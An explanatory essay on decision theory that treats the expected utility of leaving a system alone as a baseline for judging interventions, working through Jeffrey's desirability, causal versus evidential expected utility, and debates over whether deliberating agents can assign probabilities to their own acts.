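# Antecedent expected utility: the value of leaving a system alone as a baseline for judging interventions

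## What is the expected utility of a system left alone?

Antecedent expected utility is the expected utility of a situation under present probabilities, without supposing which act anyone will perform. An evaluator, someone who compares possible interventions on a system, can use it as a baseline. An intervention improves matters if its expected utility is above the baseline and worsens them if it is below. The system may be a clinic, a school or a single person facing a choice. The evaluator may be an outsider or the agent whose acts are in question.

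"Left alone" here means that the evaluator does not intervene. The agents inside the system still act, and each of their acts remains as likely as it was before.

### Probability, utility and expected utility

Probability measures how likely something is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and staying dry without one has utility 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

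The sizes of the utilities matter, not just their order. If the three utilities were 4, 2 and 8, the walker would rank the outcomes as before, but leaving the umbrella would now have an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it. Decision theorists usually interpret probabilities as someone's degrees of belief and utilities as someone's preferences, though the mathematics works equally well with objective chances and an objective measure of goodness. The baseline uses the probabilities that the evaluator holds now.

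So far we have calculated what would follow if the agent performed a given act. To calculate the baseline, we also need the act probability, which is the probability that the agent will perform that act. Suppose a friend knows that the walker takes the umbrella three times in four, regardless of the weather. The friend's expected utility for the walk is 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 4 = 4.75. This is an antecedent expected utility, and it is easy to calculate here because the walker's habits have nothing to do with the rain.

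### A physician with two types of patient

An agent's acts usually correlate with the state of the world, because agents respond to what they observe. Suppose half of a physician's patients have type A of a disease and half have type B. Treatment cures 80% of type A patients and 20% of type B patients. Without treatment, 20% of type A and 80% of type B patients recover, so treatment helps type A patients and harms type B patients. The physician identifies the type correctly 90% of the time and treats the patients who seem to be type A. Recovery has utility 1 and failure to recover has utility 0, so expected utility is the chance of recovery. The evaluator is a hospital administrator who cannot tell the types apart and is wondering whether to interfere.

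Out of 1,000 patients, the administrator should expect the following:

| Type | What the physician does | Patients | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | treats | 450 | 360 |
| A | does not treat | 50 | 10 |
| B | treats | 50 | 10 |
| B | does not treat | 450 | 360 |
| Both | | 1,000 | 740 |

The antecedent expected utility, written E[u], is therefore 0.74. An order to treat everyone would cure 80% of one half and 20% of the other, for an expected utility of 0.5. An order to treat no one would also give 0.5, with the rates for the two halves swapped. Both fall short of 0.74 because neither order lets the physician use their knowledge of the types.

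The table also contains the conditional expected utility of each act, written E[u | a], which is the expected utility on learning that the agent performs act a. To find it, keep only the cases in which the agent performs a and average over those. The physician treats 500 patients, of whom 370 recover, so E[u | treat] = 0.74. The other 500 also include 370 recoveries, so the figure for not treating is 0.74 as well. The baseline is the average of these conditional figures, weighted by the act probabilities:

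E[u] = Σₐ P(a) E[u | a]

For the physician this is 0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.74. The identity holds in general. To prove it, let w range over the complete ways things could turn out, each with probability P(w) and utility u(w). E[u] is the sum of P(w)u(w) over all of them. The agent performs exactly one act in each w, so we can group them by act. Within the group for act a, P(w) equals P(a)P(w | a), so the group contributes P(a) times its average utility, or P(a)E[u | a]. Adding up the groups gives E[u], with acts that have no chance of happening contributing nothing.

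The physician's practice is a policy, a rule that assigns acts, or probabilities of acts, to what the agent observes. Medical statisticians call such a rule a treatment regime. *Using Decision Lists to Construct Interpretable and Parsimonious Treatment Regimes* (2015) defines the value of a regime as the expected outcome if every patient in the population receives treatment according to it. The regime that the physician already follows has a value of 0.74, and each of the administrator's blanket orders has a value of 0.5.

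### Learning of an act and bringing it about

The 0.74 chance of recovery for treated patients partly reflects whom the physician chooses to treat. Nine in ten treated patients are type A, so an administrator who learns that the physician has treated a certain patient should put that patient's chance of recovery at 0.74. If the administrator instead orders treatment for a patient picked at random, that patient is as likely to be type B as type A, and the chance of recovery is 0.5.

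The second figure is the causal expected utility of treatment, written E[u | do(treat)]. For any act a, E[u | do(a)] is the expected utility if someone brings a about without changing the probabilities of anything that a does not cause. The notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* (1993) explains the distinction between observing something and bringing it about with the example of wet ground in a drought. Someone who finds the ground wet learns something about what wetted it, unless they have just watered it themselves.

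Causal models make the difference precise. Each variable that depends on others has an equation giving its value in terms of its immediate causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes a gas grill on which the knob sets the gas level, the gas and the igniter together set the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. Intervening on the flame, perhaps with kerosene and a match, replaces the flame's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. The meat cooks according to the new flame, but the knob stays where it was. In the entry's words, such an intervention forces on a variable "a value it might not have taken if the system were left alone".

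A case from that entry shows how much conditional and causal expected utility can differ. On one day in five Cheryl has a potassium deficiency that she cannot detect. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9, while on other days each has probability 0.1. She gains 1 from a banana and loses 20 from a migraine. Bananas do not cause migraines, but eating one is a sign of the deficiency, so the conditional expected utilities are about −12.08 with a banana and −2.43 without. The causal expected utilities are −4.2 with a banana and −5.2 without, because a banana that someone makes her eat is not a sign of the deficiency, and she still gains 1 from it.

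A neighbour who has no intention of interfering merely wonders how Cheryl's day will go. The probabilities of a banana and of a migraine are both 0.26, so the antecedent expected utility is 0.26 − 20 × 0.26 = −4.94. The identity gives the same answer, 0.26 × (−12.08) + 0.74 × (−2.43), but this time the two conditional figures are far apart.

Philosophers disagree about whether Cheryl herself should maximise conditional expected utility, as evidential decision theorists hold, or causal expected utility, as causal decision theorists hold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the difference is between an act that is auspicious, a good sign, and one that is efficacious. Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening*, argue that much of this dispute is misplaced and depends on whether one conditions on an event or on an action to bring it about.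 The baseline does not depend on who is right, because E[u] involves no supposition about an act. Anyone willing to give acts probabilities can compute it in the same way.

A hard intervention forces a variable to one value, as the administrator's blanket orders do. A soft intervention replaces the rule by which a variable gets its value, and the new rule may use the same information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of regular cash payments to people on parole, which raise their incomes while savings, job training and help from family still influence what each person has. For the physician, a better diagnostic test would be a soft intervention. With a test that never erred, 80% of patients of both types would recover, and expected utility would rise to 0.80.

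Real interventions are often less clean than the do-operator assumes. Shachter and Heckerman (2010), in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, call its assumptions "quite strong" and give the example of a software upgrade. The upgrade is meant to fix bugs, but it may also introduce new ones. If it does, it affects quality by a second route, and an analyst who models it as changing only the old bugs will get its value wrong.

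### Questions that need a baseline

Choosing the best act from a list requires no baseline, because subtracting the same number from every act's expected utility doesn't change their ranking. Taking the umbrella scored 5 and going without scored 4. Measured from the friend's baseline of 4.75, they score 0.25 and −0.75, so taking the umbrella is still better by 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that multiplying all utilities by a positive number and adding any constant also leaves the ranking unchanged.

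*On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) studies a planner, such as a college official, who decides which students to help and how. The planner looks for the policy with the greatest expected utility after subtracting the cost of acting and the expected utility without any action. The expected utility without action is the same for every policy, so subtracting it doesn't change which policy the planner picks, but it does change how much the planner can claim to have achieved.

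Ranking interventions does not show whether any of them is better than leaving the system alone. The administrator's two orders tie at 0.5, but comparing only those two would not reveal that each leads to 240 fewer recoveries per thousand patients than giving no order. Pearl builds the comparison with a baseline into the meaning of "ought", so that you ought to do A if the expected utility of doing it is much higher than the expected utility with your present beliefs left unaltered.

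We measure how much an intervention achieves by the difference between its expected utility and the baseline. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, uses a difference rather than, say, a ratio because the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every utility in the physician's clinic changes the ratio of treating everyone to the baseline from about 0.68 to about 0.98, although nothing in the clinic has changed, while the difference remains −0.24. Vassend proves that, given some mild conditions, the difference is the only measure of added value that remains valid under every permissible change of scale, apart from a choice of unit.

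Health researchers make the same subtraction. They typically compare outcomes under a hypothetical intervention with the observed outcomes, according to *Efficient estimation of longitudinal treatment effects using difference-in-differences and machine learning* (2024). In *Causes and consequences of child growth faltering in low-resource settings*, the "population intervention effect" is how much a population's average growth score would change if everyone's exposure to some factor moved to an ideal level.

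The size of an improvement can depend heavily on what the planner knows. In the simplest case that Liu and colleagues work through, an outcome is good only if two independent conditions hold. Suppose a student stays in college only if they have time to study and have grasped the prerequisites. If each condition fails with probability 0.25, the baseline is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. Suppose also that repairing one condition reduces utility by 0.1. A planner who can check only the first condition should repair it where it fails and repair the second where the first holds. This yields a net gain of 0.275 over the baseline. A planner who can foresee exactly which students will drop out, but not why, gains only about 0.144.

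An evaluator may also have to decide whether the power to intervene is worth having. Shachter and Heckerman start from a reference diagram, a model in which every possible intervention is set to "idle", and calculate how much its value would change with an intervention in place. The "value of do" is the most one should pay to fix a variable at its best single value instead of leaving it idle. The "value of control" is the most one should pay a hypothetical wizard to choose the best rule for setting the variable based on its causes. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) points out that the value of control is at least as large as the value of do, because a rule can prescribe the same value in every case.

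Fixing treatment at either value lowers expected utility by 0.24, so the power to issue blanket orders is worth nothing to an administrator who is free not to use it, and an administrator who had to use it would be better off without it. Control over the physician's diagnosis is worth 0.80 − 0.74 = 0.06.

### Other names for the quantity

The name "antecedent expected utility" is uncommon and is not tied to any one author. In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, the quantity is the desirability of a proposition that is certain to be true, and Pearl writes it as the utility of "true". For Shachter and Heckerman, it is the value of the reference diagram. In reinforcement learning, it is the value of a state, V(s), which researchers subtract from the value of taking an act in that state to get the act's "advantage". Vassend treats the advantage as an instance of his own difference.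 Statisticians speak of the expected outcome under the "observational regime", as in *A Bayesian approach to Mendelian randomization with multiple pleiotropic variants*, or under the "observed regime", as in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (2026). Epidemiologists call the undisturbed state the "natural course", as in *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance*.

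## How does a baseline turn a ranking into a judgement of good or bad?

A ranking shows which of two prospects is better, but not whether either is good. *Utility*, a chapter of the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's lecture notes on rational choice, gives the example of someone who would rather be hungry than dead but wants neither. To call hunger bad, we have to say what it is worse than. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey compared every prospect with a proposition that is certain to be true. The desirability of that proposition is the antecedent expected utility.

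### Acts as propositions

A proposition, in Jeffrey's theory, is a set of possible worlds, and a world is one complete way things could turn out. "The physician treats the next patient" is a proposition, and so is "Tomorrow will be sunny". Acts are just propositions that an agent can make true at will, as Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, put it. Every proposition A has a probability P(A) and, unless it is impossible, a desirability des(A). Jeffrey, in *Decision*, a later restatement of the theory, defines desirability as expected utility given that the proposition is true:

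des(A) = E[u | A]

The desirability of an act is therefore its conditional expected utility, described in the previous section. But the ranking also covers things nobody chooses. For example, people can prefer a sunny day to a rainy one even though they can't control the weather.

The probabilities and utilities belong to whoever is judging, so "good" here means good according to the evaluator's own beliefs and preferences. Hájek (2004), in *In Memory of Richard Jeffrey*, notes that even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger does not violate the theory.

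Jeffrey's main axiom concerns propositions that can come true in more than one way. If A and B are incompatible, and at least one of them has some chance of being true, then

des(A or B) = [P(A) des(A) + P(B) des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

*Utility* explains the axiom with a picnic that will take place in Alder Park, Buckeye Park or Cedar Park. Suppose Alder has desirability 10 and probability 0.3, while Buckeye has desirability 4 and probability 0.1. Someone who learns only that the picnic will not be in Cedar Park should expect a desirability of (3 + 0.4) / 0.4 = 8.5, which is close to 10 because Alder is the likelier of the two. Without dividing by 0.4, the combined probability of the two parks, the result would be 3.4, which is worse than either park. Unlikely prospects would all have a desirability near zero, even though being unlikely doesn't make something undesirable. Bradley (2006), in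 *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarises the idea in a slogan: a prospect is never better than the best way of realising it, or worse than the worst.

### The tautology as baseline

Now apply the axiom to A and its negation, not-A. The two are incompatible and one of them must be true, so "A or not-A" is a tautology, written T. Their probabilities add up to 1, and the axiom becomes

P(A) des(A) + P(not-A) des(not-A) = des(T)

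T is true in every world, so des(T) = E[u]. The equation is the previous section's identity with two alternatives. The baseline is therefore in Jeffrey's ranking, alongside sunny days and medical treatments.

The baseline has the same value however we divide up the possibilities. We calculated Cheryl's baseline of −4.94 by separating the days when she eats a banana from the days when she doesn't. If we separate the days by her potassium level instead, her expected utility is 0.9 − 18 = −17.1 with a deficiency and 0.1 − 2 = −1.9 without one. Weighting these by their probabilities gives 0.2 × (−17.1) + 0.8 × (−1.9) = −4.94 again. Bradley and Stefánsson count this as an advantage over Leonard Savage's rival theory, which requires the user to find states of the world whose probabilities do not depend on the act.

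### Good, bad and indifferent

Jeffrey calls a proposition good if it ranks above T, bad if it ranks below T, and indifferent if it ranks level with T. To see what follows, subtract des(T) from des(A) and use the equation above:

des(A) − des(T) = P(not-A) × [des(A) − des(not-A)]

The same steps for not-A give

des(not-A) − des(T) = −P(A) × [des(A) − des(not-A)]

The bracket is the same in both lines and the signs are opposite, so if A and not-A both have nonzero probability, A lies above the baseline exactly when not-A lies below it.

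Jeffrey warns that preferring A to B does not imply preferring B's being false to A's being false, and the baseline also helps to explain why. His example is death before dishonour. Suppose A is that a certain person is dead tomorrow, B is that they are dishonoured today, and they do not intend to outlive a dishonour.

| Case | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Dead and dishonoured | 0.33 | 0 |
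| Dead, not dishonoured | 0.33 | 1 |
| Alive and dishonoured | 0.01 | −100 |
| Alive, not dishonoured | 0.33 | 10 |

Death has a desirability of 0.5 and dishonour −2.9, so this person prefers death to dishonour. But escaping death has a desirability of 6.8 and escaping dishonour only 5.5, so the person also prefers escaping death to escaping dishonour. Death and dishonour are both bad because they fall below the baseline of 2.63. Preferring A to B can fail to imply preferring not-B to not-A only when A and B are on the same side of the baseline, as they are here. If A were good and B bad, not-A would be bad and not-B good, so the person would prefer not-B to not-A.

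### The baseline moves

Suppose a teacher thinks a pupil has a 0.2 chance of revising for an exam. The teacher rates the desirability of revision at 10 and of no revision at 5. The baseline is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6, so revision is 4 above it. Then the teacher hears that the pupil has kept the weekend free for work, and raises the probability to 0.9. The baseline rises to 9.5, and revision is now only 0.5 above it.

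| P(revision) | Baseline | Revision, relative to baseline | No revision, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | +4 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | +0.5 | −4.5 |
| 0.99 | 9.95 | +0.05 | −4.95 |

Revision's lead over the baseline shrinks as revision becomes more likely, even though revision is just as useful as before. The lead is P(not-A) times the difference between des(A) and des(not-A), which stays at 5. When P(A) reaches 1, des(A) equals des(T).

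The table holds the figures of 10 and 5 fixed while the probability changes, but sometimes they change too. In an example from Bradley (2007), *The kinematics of belief and desire*, someone hears that a traveller is going to take the bus. The hearer may infer that the traveller knows the bus to be reliable, and so think a late arrival by bus less likely than before. Similarly, the teacher might infer from news of the free weekend that the pupil is more diligent than they had thought, and then both desirabilities should go up.

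If desirabilities are fixed, a change in probability can make a good act bad when there are three acts, but not when there are two, because then the judgement depends only on which act is better. Suppose a pupil may revise thoroughly (10), skim the notes (6) or do nothing (2). If the three are equally likely, the baseline is 6 and skimming is indifferent. If thorough revision has probability 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, the baseline is 7.6 and skimming is bad. If doing nothing has probability 0.6 instead, the baseline is 4.4 and skimming is good. The ranking of the acts is the same in all three cases, so whether an act counts as good depends partly on how well the evaluator already expected the agent to behave.

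Bradley retells a puzzle from Wolfgang Spohn and Ethan Bolker about the extreme case. An agent judges A to be good, decides to do it and is sure of succeeding. P(A) is then 1, so des(A) equals des(T), and the agent seems to have become indifferent to what they decided to do. Bradley replies that the puzzle confuses the agent's state of mind before the decision with their state of mind after it. A was above the baseline before the decision and is level with it afterwards. Growing confidence also doesn't undermine the reason for acting, since A and not-A drop by the same amount relative to the baseline, as the last two columns of the table show. Jeffrey's own response was that the indifference is "predicated on the very fact that you are enacting A". The puzzle and both replies assume that agents can assign probabilities to their own acts, which some philosophers deny.

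### Where to put zero

The desirability of a tautology, des(T), is commonly set at zero, so that good propositions have positive desirability and bad ones negative. The reason is that a tautology is never news, so it can't be good or bad news. Bradley makes this an axiom, to match the axiom that T has probability 1, and remarks that Jeffrey usually treated it as a scaling convention. On this scale, the teacher's figure for revising starts at 4 and ends at 0.5, and the figure for not revising starts at −1 and ends at −4.5.

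Holding the baseline at zero causes a difficulty for fully specified worlds. A world can come true in only one way, so its desirability shouldn't depend on anyone's beliefs. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, calls the desirabilities of worlds an agent's "basic values" and asks what happens to them when the agent learns something. Suppose two worlds are equally likely and have basic values of +1 and −1, so the baseline is 0. The agent then learns that the second world is the actual one. If basic values stay the same, that world still has a desirability of −1, and the baseline falls to −1. If the baseline has to stay at 0, the world's desirability rises from −1 to 0, although nothing in it has changed. We can't keep both the basic values and a baseline of zero unless the agent learns something whose desirability already equalled the baseline.

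Bradley keeps T at zero by subtracting a number k from every desirability after a change of belief. This number is the new average on the old scale minus the old baseline. For the teacher, k is 9.5 − 6 = 3.5, so the desirability of revision falls from 4 to 0.5. Bradley interprets k as how much better the world has turned out than the agent initially believed.

Philosophers have drawn major conclusions from this choice of scale. According to a view called Invariance, supposing that A is true does not change its desirability, des(A). Orri Stefánsson, whose argument Schwarz discusses, objected that once we suppose A is true, it is no longer news, so its desirability should be zero. David Lewis had argued that desiring something cannot be a matter of believing it to be good, because this idea conflicts with Bayesian decision theory. *Desire Expectation Invariance* rejects Lewis's argument because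 it assumes Invariance.

Schwarz thinks a debate over which scale is correct is like asking whether temperature is really in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Invariance follows if basic values stay fixed, and Stefánsson's objection follows if the zero moves. Schwarz credits the point to Jeffrey's *A note on the kinematics of preference* (1977) and recommends sticking to one scale.

The choice doesn't affect how we judge an act today, since revision is 4 above the baseline on either scale, but it does affect comparisons over time. If T is always zero, the baseline is always zero, and the teacher can record that the pupil's prospects improved from 6 to 9.5 only by keeping a separate tally of k. An evaluator who wants to know whether a school is doing better than last year should hold basic values fixed and let the baseline move.

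A ranking may not settle how far each option is above or below the baseline. Hájek points out that preferences determine a unique set of probabilities only if desirabilities have no upper or lower limit. Otherwise, by a theorem of Bolker's, different pairs of probabilities and desirabilities fit the same preferences. The teacher's ranking fits a probability of 0.2, with revision 4 above the baseline and no revision 1 below. It fits a probability of 0.28 equally well, with revision about 2.86 above and no revision about 1.11 below, provided that nothing in the ranking is 10 or more below the baseline in the first version. Revision is good and its absence bad in both versions, because those judgements depend only on where T comes in the ranking. To say how good revision is, the evaluator needs probabilities from another source, such as a record of how often pupils revise.

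### Desirability as a price

Bradley also defends the zero by interpreting desirability as willingness to pay. If each extra unit of money adds the same utility, the desirability of A is the fair price for having A come true. A tautology is true whether or not anyone pays, so its price is zero. The teacher should pay up to 4 to guarantee revision when it is unlikely, but only 0.5 when its probability is 0.9, because nine times out of ten it would have happened anyway.

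This interpretation gives a definite answer to the question about suppositions. In Schwarz's illustration, two independent benefits are worth $5 each and $10 together. Someone who already has one should pay $5 for the other, not $10. In general, with T at zero, the desirability of A on the supposition that B is true is des(A and B) − des(B). Bradley argues that anyone whose prices break this rule is open to exploitation. If they would pay $12 for the pair but trade each benefit separately for $5, a dealer could sell them the pair, buy the benefits back one at a time, and keep $2. Bradley admits that the argument is rough, since truths are hard to buy and sell, and money does not have constant utility.

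Schwarz replies that other ways of thinking about desirability support the opposite conclusion. If we measure desirability by how happy someone would be to learn that something is true, then a person who already has one benefit and learns of the other should be as happy as a person with both. Neither intuition settles the matter. But prices are still useful to an evaluator because interventions usually cost something, and the gap between des(A) and the baseline looks like the most it could be worth paying to ensure A. That is right only if A has the same consequences when someone pays for it as when it happens by itself.

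### Good news and good results

A baseline often doesn't turn a ranking into a judgement of good or bad. Bradley describes desirability as a measure of how good it would be to learn that something is true, "rather than how good it would be to make it so". The encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* says that people call the theory evidentialist for this reason. An obvious objection is that someone deciding what to do should care about what each act would achieve, not what it is a sign of.

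Jeffrey examines the objection through a hypothesis that the statistician R. A. Fisher took seriously in the 1950s, that one gene might incline people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. In the example, a smoker believes this and thinks there is a 0.3 chance of having the bad version of the gene. People with the bad version continue smoking with probability 0.9 and get cancer with probability 0.2. For people with the good version, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01. Smoking itself does no harm here, but the probability of cancer is 0.093 for a smoker who continues and 0.025 for one who quits. With Jeffrey's utilities, continuing is 1.8 less desirable than quitting. But if the smoker found out which version they had, continuing would be more desirable than quitting, by 4.2 with the bad version and by 4.96 with the good one.

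Jeffrey's differences are consistent with utilities of 100 for continuing to smoke without cancer, 95 for quitting without it, 1 for continuing with it and 0 for quitting with it. The baseline is then 91.5, so continuing is bad, with a desirability of 90.8, and quitting is good, with a desirability of 92.6. But making the smoker continue without changing the gene would give an expected utility of 93.4, and making them quit would give 88.6, which reverses both verdicts. So an act can be good in Jeffrey's sense even though bringing it about would make matters worse.

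Jeffrey defends the theory by arguing that Fisher's smoker does not face a real decision. In an ordinary decision, people's probabilities for their own acts change as they deliberate, but the probability of each result given each act stays the same. Jeffrey argues that desirability is an adequate guide to choice when this condition holds. For Fisher's smoker, the probabilities given the gene stay the same, but the probability of cancer given smoking changes as the smoker learns more about which version of the gene they have. The gene has already fixed the odds that they will continue smoking, at either nine to one in favour or even, and they are only finding out which. Jeffrey says the same of Newcomb problems in general, in which acts are mere symptoms of conditions that the agent would change if they could. He compares these problems to Escher's staircase, where every step makes sense but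 the whole does not.

This reply protects the theory by narrowing it. Jeffrey concedes that a smoker who accepted Fisher's hypothesis would be foolish to quit, and he had elsewhere accepted Newcomb problems as genuine decisions. A less cautious evidential decision theorist could still argue that the smoker should quit, because people who quit get cancer less often and the smoker doesn't know which version of the gene they have. Few people who believed Fisher's hypothesis would find that a good reason to give up something they enjoyed.

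In any case, the reply is of little help to an evaluator who is not the agent, because it depends on the agent's own point of view. The agent sees acts as choices to make, but to an outsider they are very often symptoms, as the physician's treatments are symptoms of the patient's type. By Jeffrey's definitions, the administrator should be indifferent to news that the physician has treated someone, even though an order to treat everyone would do harm. The administrator should compare des(T) with the expected utility of giving the order, not with the desirability of the act ordered.

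## Can an agent assign probabilities to its own acts?

In the umbrella example, a friend valued the walk at 4.75 using the probability that the walker would take the umbrella. To do the same calculation while still deciding, the walker needs to assign a probability to their own choice. Several philosophers deny that a person can do this while deliberating.

The philosopher Isaac Levi's slogan for this view is "deliberation crowds out prediction". In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) distinguishes two versions. The weak thesis is that people making a choice do not assign a probability of 0 or 1 to any of their options, and the strong thesis is that they do not assign their options any probabilities at all. The baseline can still be calculated under the weak thesis, because probabilities between 0 and 1 are enough. But if the strong thesis is true,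 E[u] is undefined for someone who is still choosing.

The strong thesis also rules out probabilities for many other events. Rabinowicz points out that if an event depends on the act, the agent could use the event's probability to work out the missing act probability. The agent could also work it out from the baseline. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 4, so a walker who values the walk at 4.75 must think they will take it with probability 0.75. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, knowing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Under the strong thesis, he can't say how likely she is to worry until he has decided.

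The strong thesis concerns only unconditional probabilities, so an agent can still have conditional expected utilities. Suppose again that a pupil values thorough revision at 10, skimming the notes at 6 and doing nothing at 2. Any average that gives each act some weight lies between 2 and 10, so the pupil can still call thorough revision good and doing nothing bad, but can't say whether skimming is good.

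### Betting on one's own act

The main argument for the strong thesis relies on measuring belief through bets. A bet on A has a price C and pays a stake S if A is true. The bet is fair for a person who would be equally willing to buy or sell it. If someone thinks 90 is a fair price for a bet that pays 200 if it rains, their betting rate C/S is 90/200 = 0.45, which we can take as their probability of rain.

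In 1977 Wolfgang Spohn argued that this method fails when people bet on what they are about to do. The argument, as Rabinowicz reconstructs it, goes as follows for a choice of wine:

1. A diner likes white wine better than red by 4 units of utility. A bookmaker offers bets that the diner will order red.
2. One bet costs 10 and pays 15. If the diner buys it and orders red, they gain 5 from the bet and lose 4 on the wine, so they do better than by ordering white. They should buy the bet and order red.
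3. Another bet costs 4 and pays 6. It yields a gain of only 2, which doesn't make up for the worse wine. The diner should refuse the bet and order white.
4. The two bets have the same rate, since 10/15 and 4/6 both equal 2/3. If the diner's willingness to bet reflected a probability of ordering red, they would treat the bets alike.
5. The diner's willingness therefore depends on the gain, S − C, and not on the rate, C/S. The diner has no betting rate for ordering red. If probabilities are betting rates, the diner has no probability for it either.

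A bet on one's own act gives the bettor a reason to perform it, so the diner's response shows what it would take to change their mind rather than what they believe.

Rabinowicz objects that step 2 assumes the diner is certain to order red after buying the bet. A diner who bought it and then ordered white would lose 10. With these numbers, the bet is worth buying only if the diner is at least 10/11 sure of ordering red. The weak thesis rules out certainty about what one will choose, so an argument for the strong thesis should not depend on such certainty.

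The argument doesn't require certainty. If the offer of a bet merely makes the diner more likely to order red, it has already changed the belief it was meant to measure. Rabinowicz accepts this, but concludes that probabilities are not always betting rates. Hájek gives an example that doesn't involve choice. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so. We wouldn't conclude from this that people have no beliefs about whether they will sleep. The betting argument shows that bets are a poor way to measure beliefs about one's own present acts. It would rule out such beliefs only if believing something were nothing more than being ready to bet on it.

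Rabinowicz also describes a bet that would avoid the problem. The diner promises to take whichever side of a bet on red the bookmaker chooses, with no idea which side that will be. The promise gives the diner no reason to prefer either wine. Suppose the bet costs C and pays 10 if the diner orders red. If the diner's probability of ordering red is 0.3, buying the bet is worth 3 − C and selling it is worth C − 3. A diner who judges the promise by its worst case will make it only if C = 3, which reveals the probability of 0.3. Rabinowicz admits that such complete ignorance of the bookmaker's choice is rare, so the method has little practical use, but it does connect the diner's belief to something they would do.

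### Levi's argument

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, treats the wine and the bet as a single choice. Suppose the diner prefers white, and the bookmaker offers a bet that they will order white. The diner can order either wine and can accept or refuse the bet, which makes four options. If the bet costs no more than the stake, no option is better than ordering white and accepting the bet, because the diner controls the result. The diner should therefore pay up to the full stake, so their betting rate is 1. If betting rates are probabilities, the diner is certain to order white.

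Levi also holds that an act is not an option for someone who is certain not to do it. Red is then no longer an option, and the only option left is the best one. The same reasoning applies to any choice, so principles of rational choice would never rule anything out. To avoid this result, Levi adopts the strong thesis. He calls the probabilities that deliberating agents have for their options "a useless epiphenomenon" for deliberation, though he doesn't claim that having them is incoherent.

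Rabinowicz replies that people can be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate if they might not change lanes. Similarly, a diner who might yet order red should not pay 10 for a bet that pays 10 if they order white. Levi answers that this doubt does not arise if ordering white and accepting the bet is a single option. If the diner considers the bet by itself, they are no longer deciding about the wine.

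Levi seems to be right about the combined choice, but this doesn't show that the diner has no belief about what they will order. The betting rate of 1 reflects the diner's control over the order. Levi himself says a betting rate in this setting does not reveal a degree of belief.

Hájek objects to the idea that a rational diner must be certain of ordering white wine. Rational people can doubt that they will act rationally, since they have seen themselves fail. Even someone who is sure of choosing the best option may not know yet which one it is, which is why they are deliberating. Being certain that you will order white also doesn't make you unable to order red.

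A case in Skyrms's *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990) supports the first of these objections. A "mean demon" predicts which of two acts a person will choose and attaches a loss to that act, 50 for one and 100 for the other. The act it did not predict carries no loss. If the person becomes sure that they will do one act, the other looks better, so they can't consistently know in advance that they will choose the act with the higher expected utility.

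### Do deliberating agents need act probabilities?

Spohn also made the simpler argument that people choose the act they like most, however probable it is, so act probabilities play no role in choice and there is no point in attributing them to the person choosing. He is right that ranking acts doesn't require their probabilities, but an evaluator also wants to know how much an intervention would improve on what is likely to happen anyway.

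It also doesn't follow that people lack these probabilities. Hájek quotes Edward Elliott's comparison with the utilities of events outside our control, which play no role in choice in standard decision theory, even though we can prefer one such event to another. Rabinowicz suggests that act probabilities are useful even during deliberation, because people can spend less time on unattractive options they are unlikely to choose. These probabilities may also matter when an act is evidence about its own consequences, in which case they can shift as the agent deliberates.

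Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, interprets the probabilities in such cases as predictions while the agent is deliberating. If deliberation settles with more than one act still possible, the probabilities then measure how strongly the agent is motivated towards each act and are "no longer straight predictions". The baseline requires predictions, so an evaluator should not assume that these final probabilities are the right weights.

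### Deciding and forecasting

Everyday judgements seem to count against the strong thesis. In Hájek's example, someone choosing a wine can judge that they are more likely to order red than a shot of petrol. Someone weighing two job offers would naturally think they had become more likely to accept one if that university added $10,000 to the salary, even though they hadn't decided. People also have evidence about themselves that onlookers lack, such as a slight leaning towards the red. Hájek finds it strange that their probabilities should vanish when they start deliberating and reappear when they stop.

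Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that similar gaps are common. Suppose Miss Marple is 75% confident that the butler did it, and then discovers new evidence. While she works out what it means, her 75% is out of date and she has nothing to replace it with. They suggest that a deliberating agent is also between two states of belief. The comparison makes the gap less mysterious, but unlike Marple, an agent who starts deliberating may have no new evidence.

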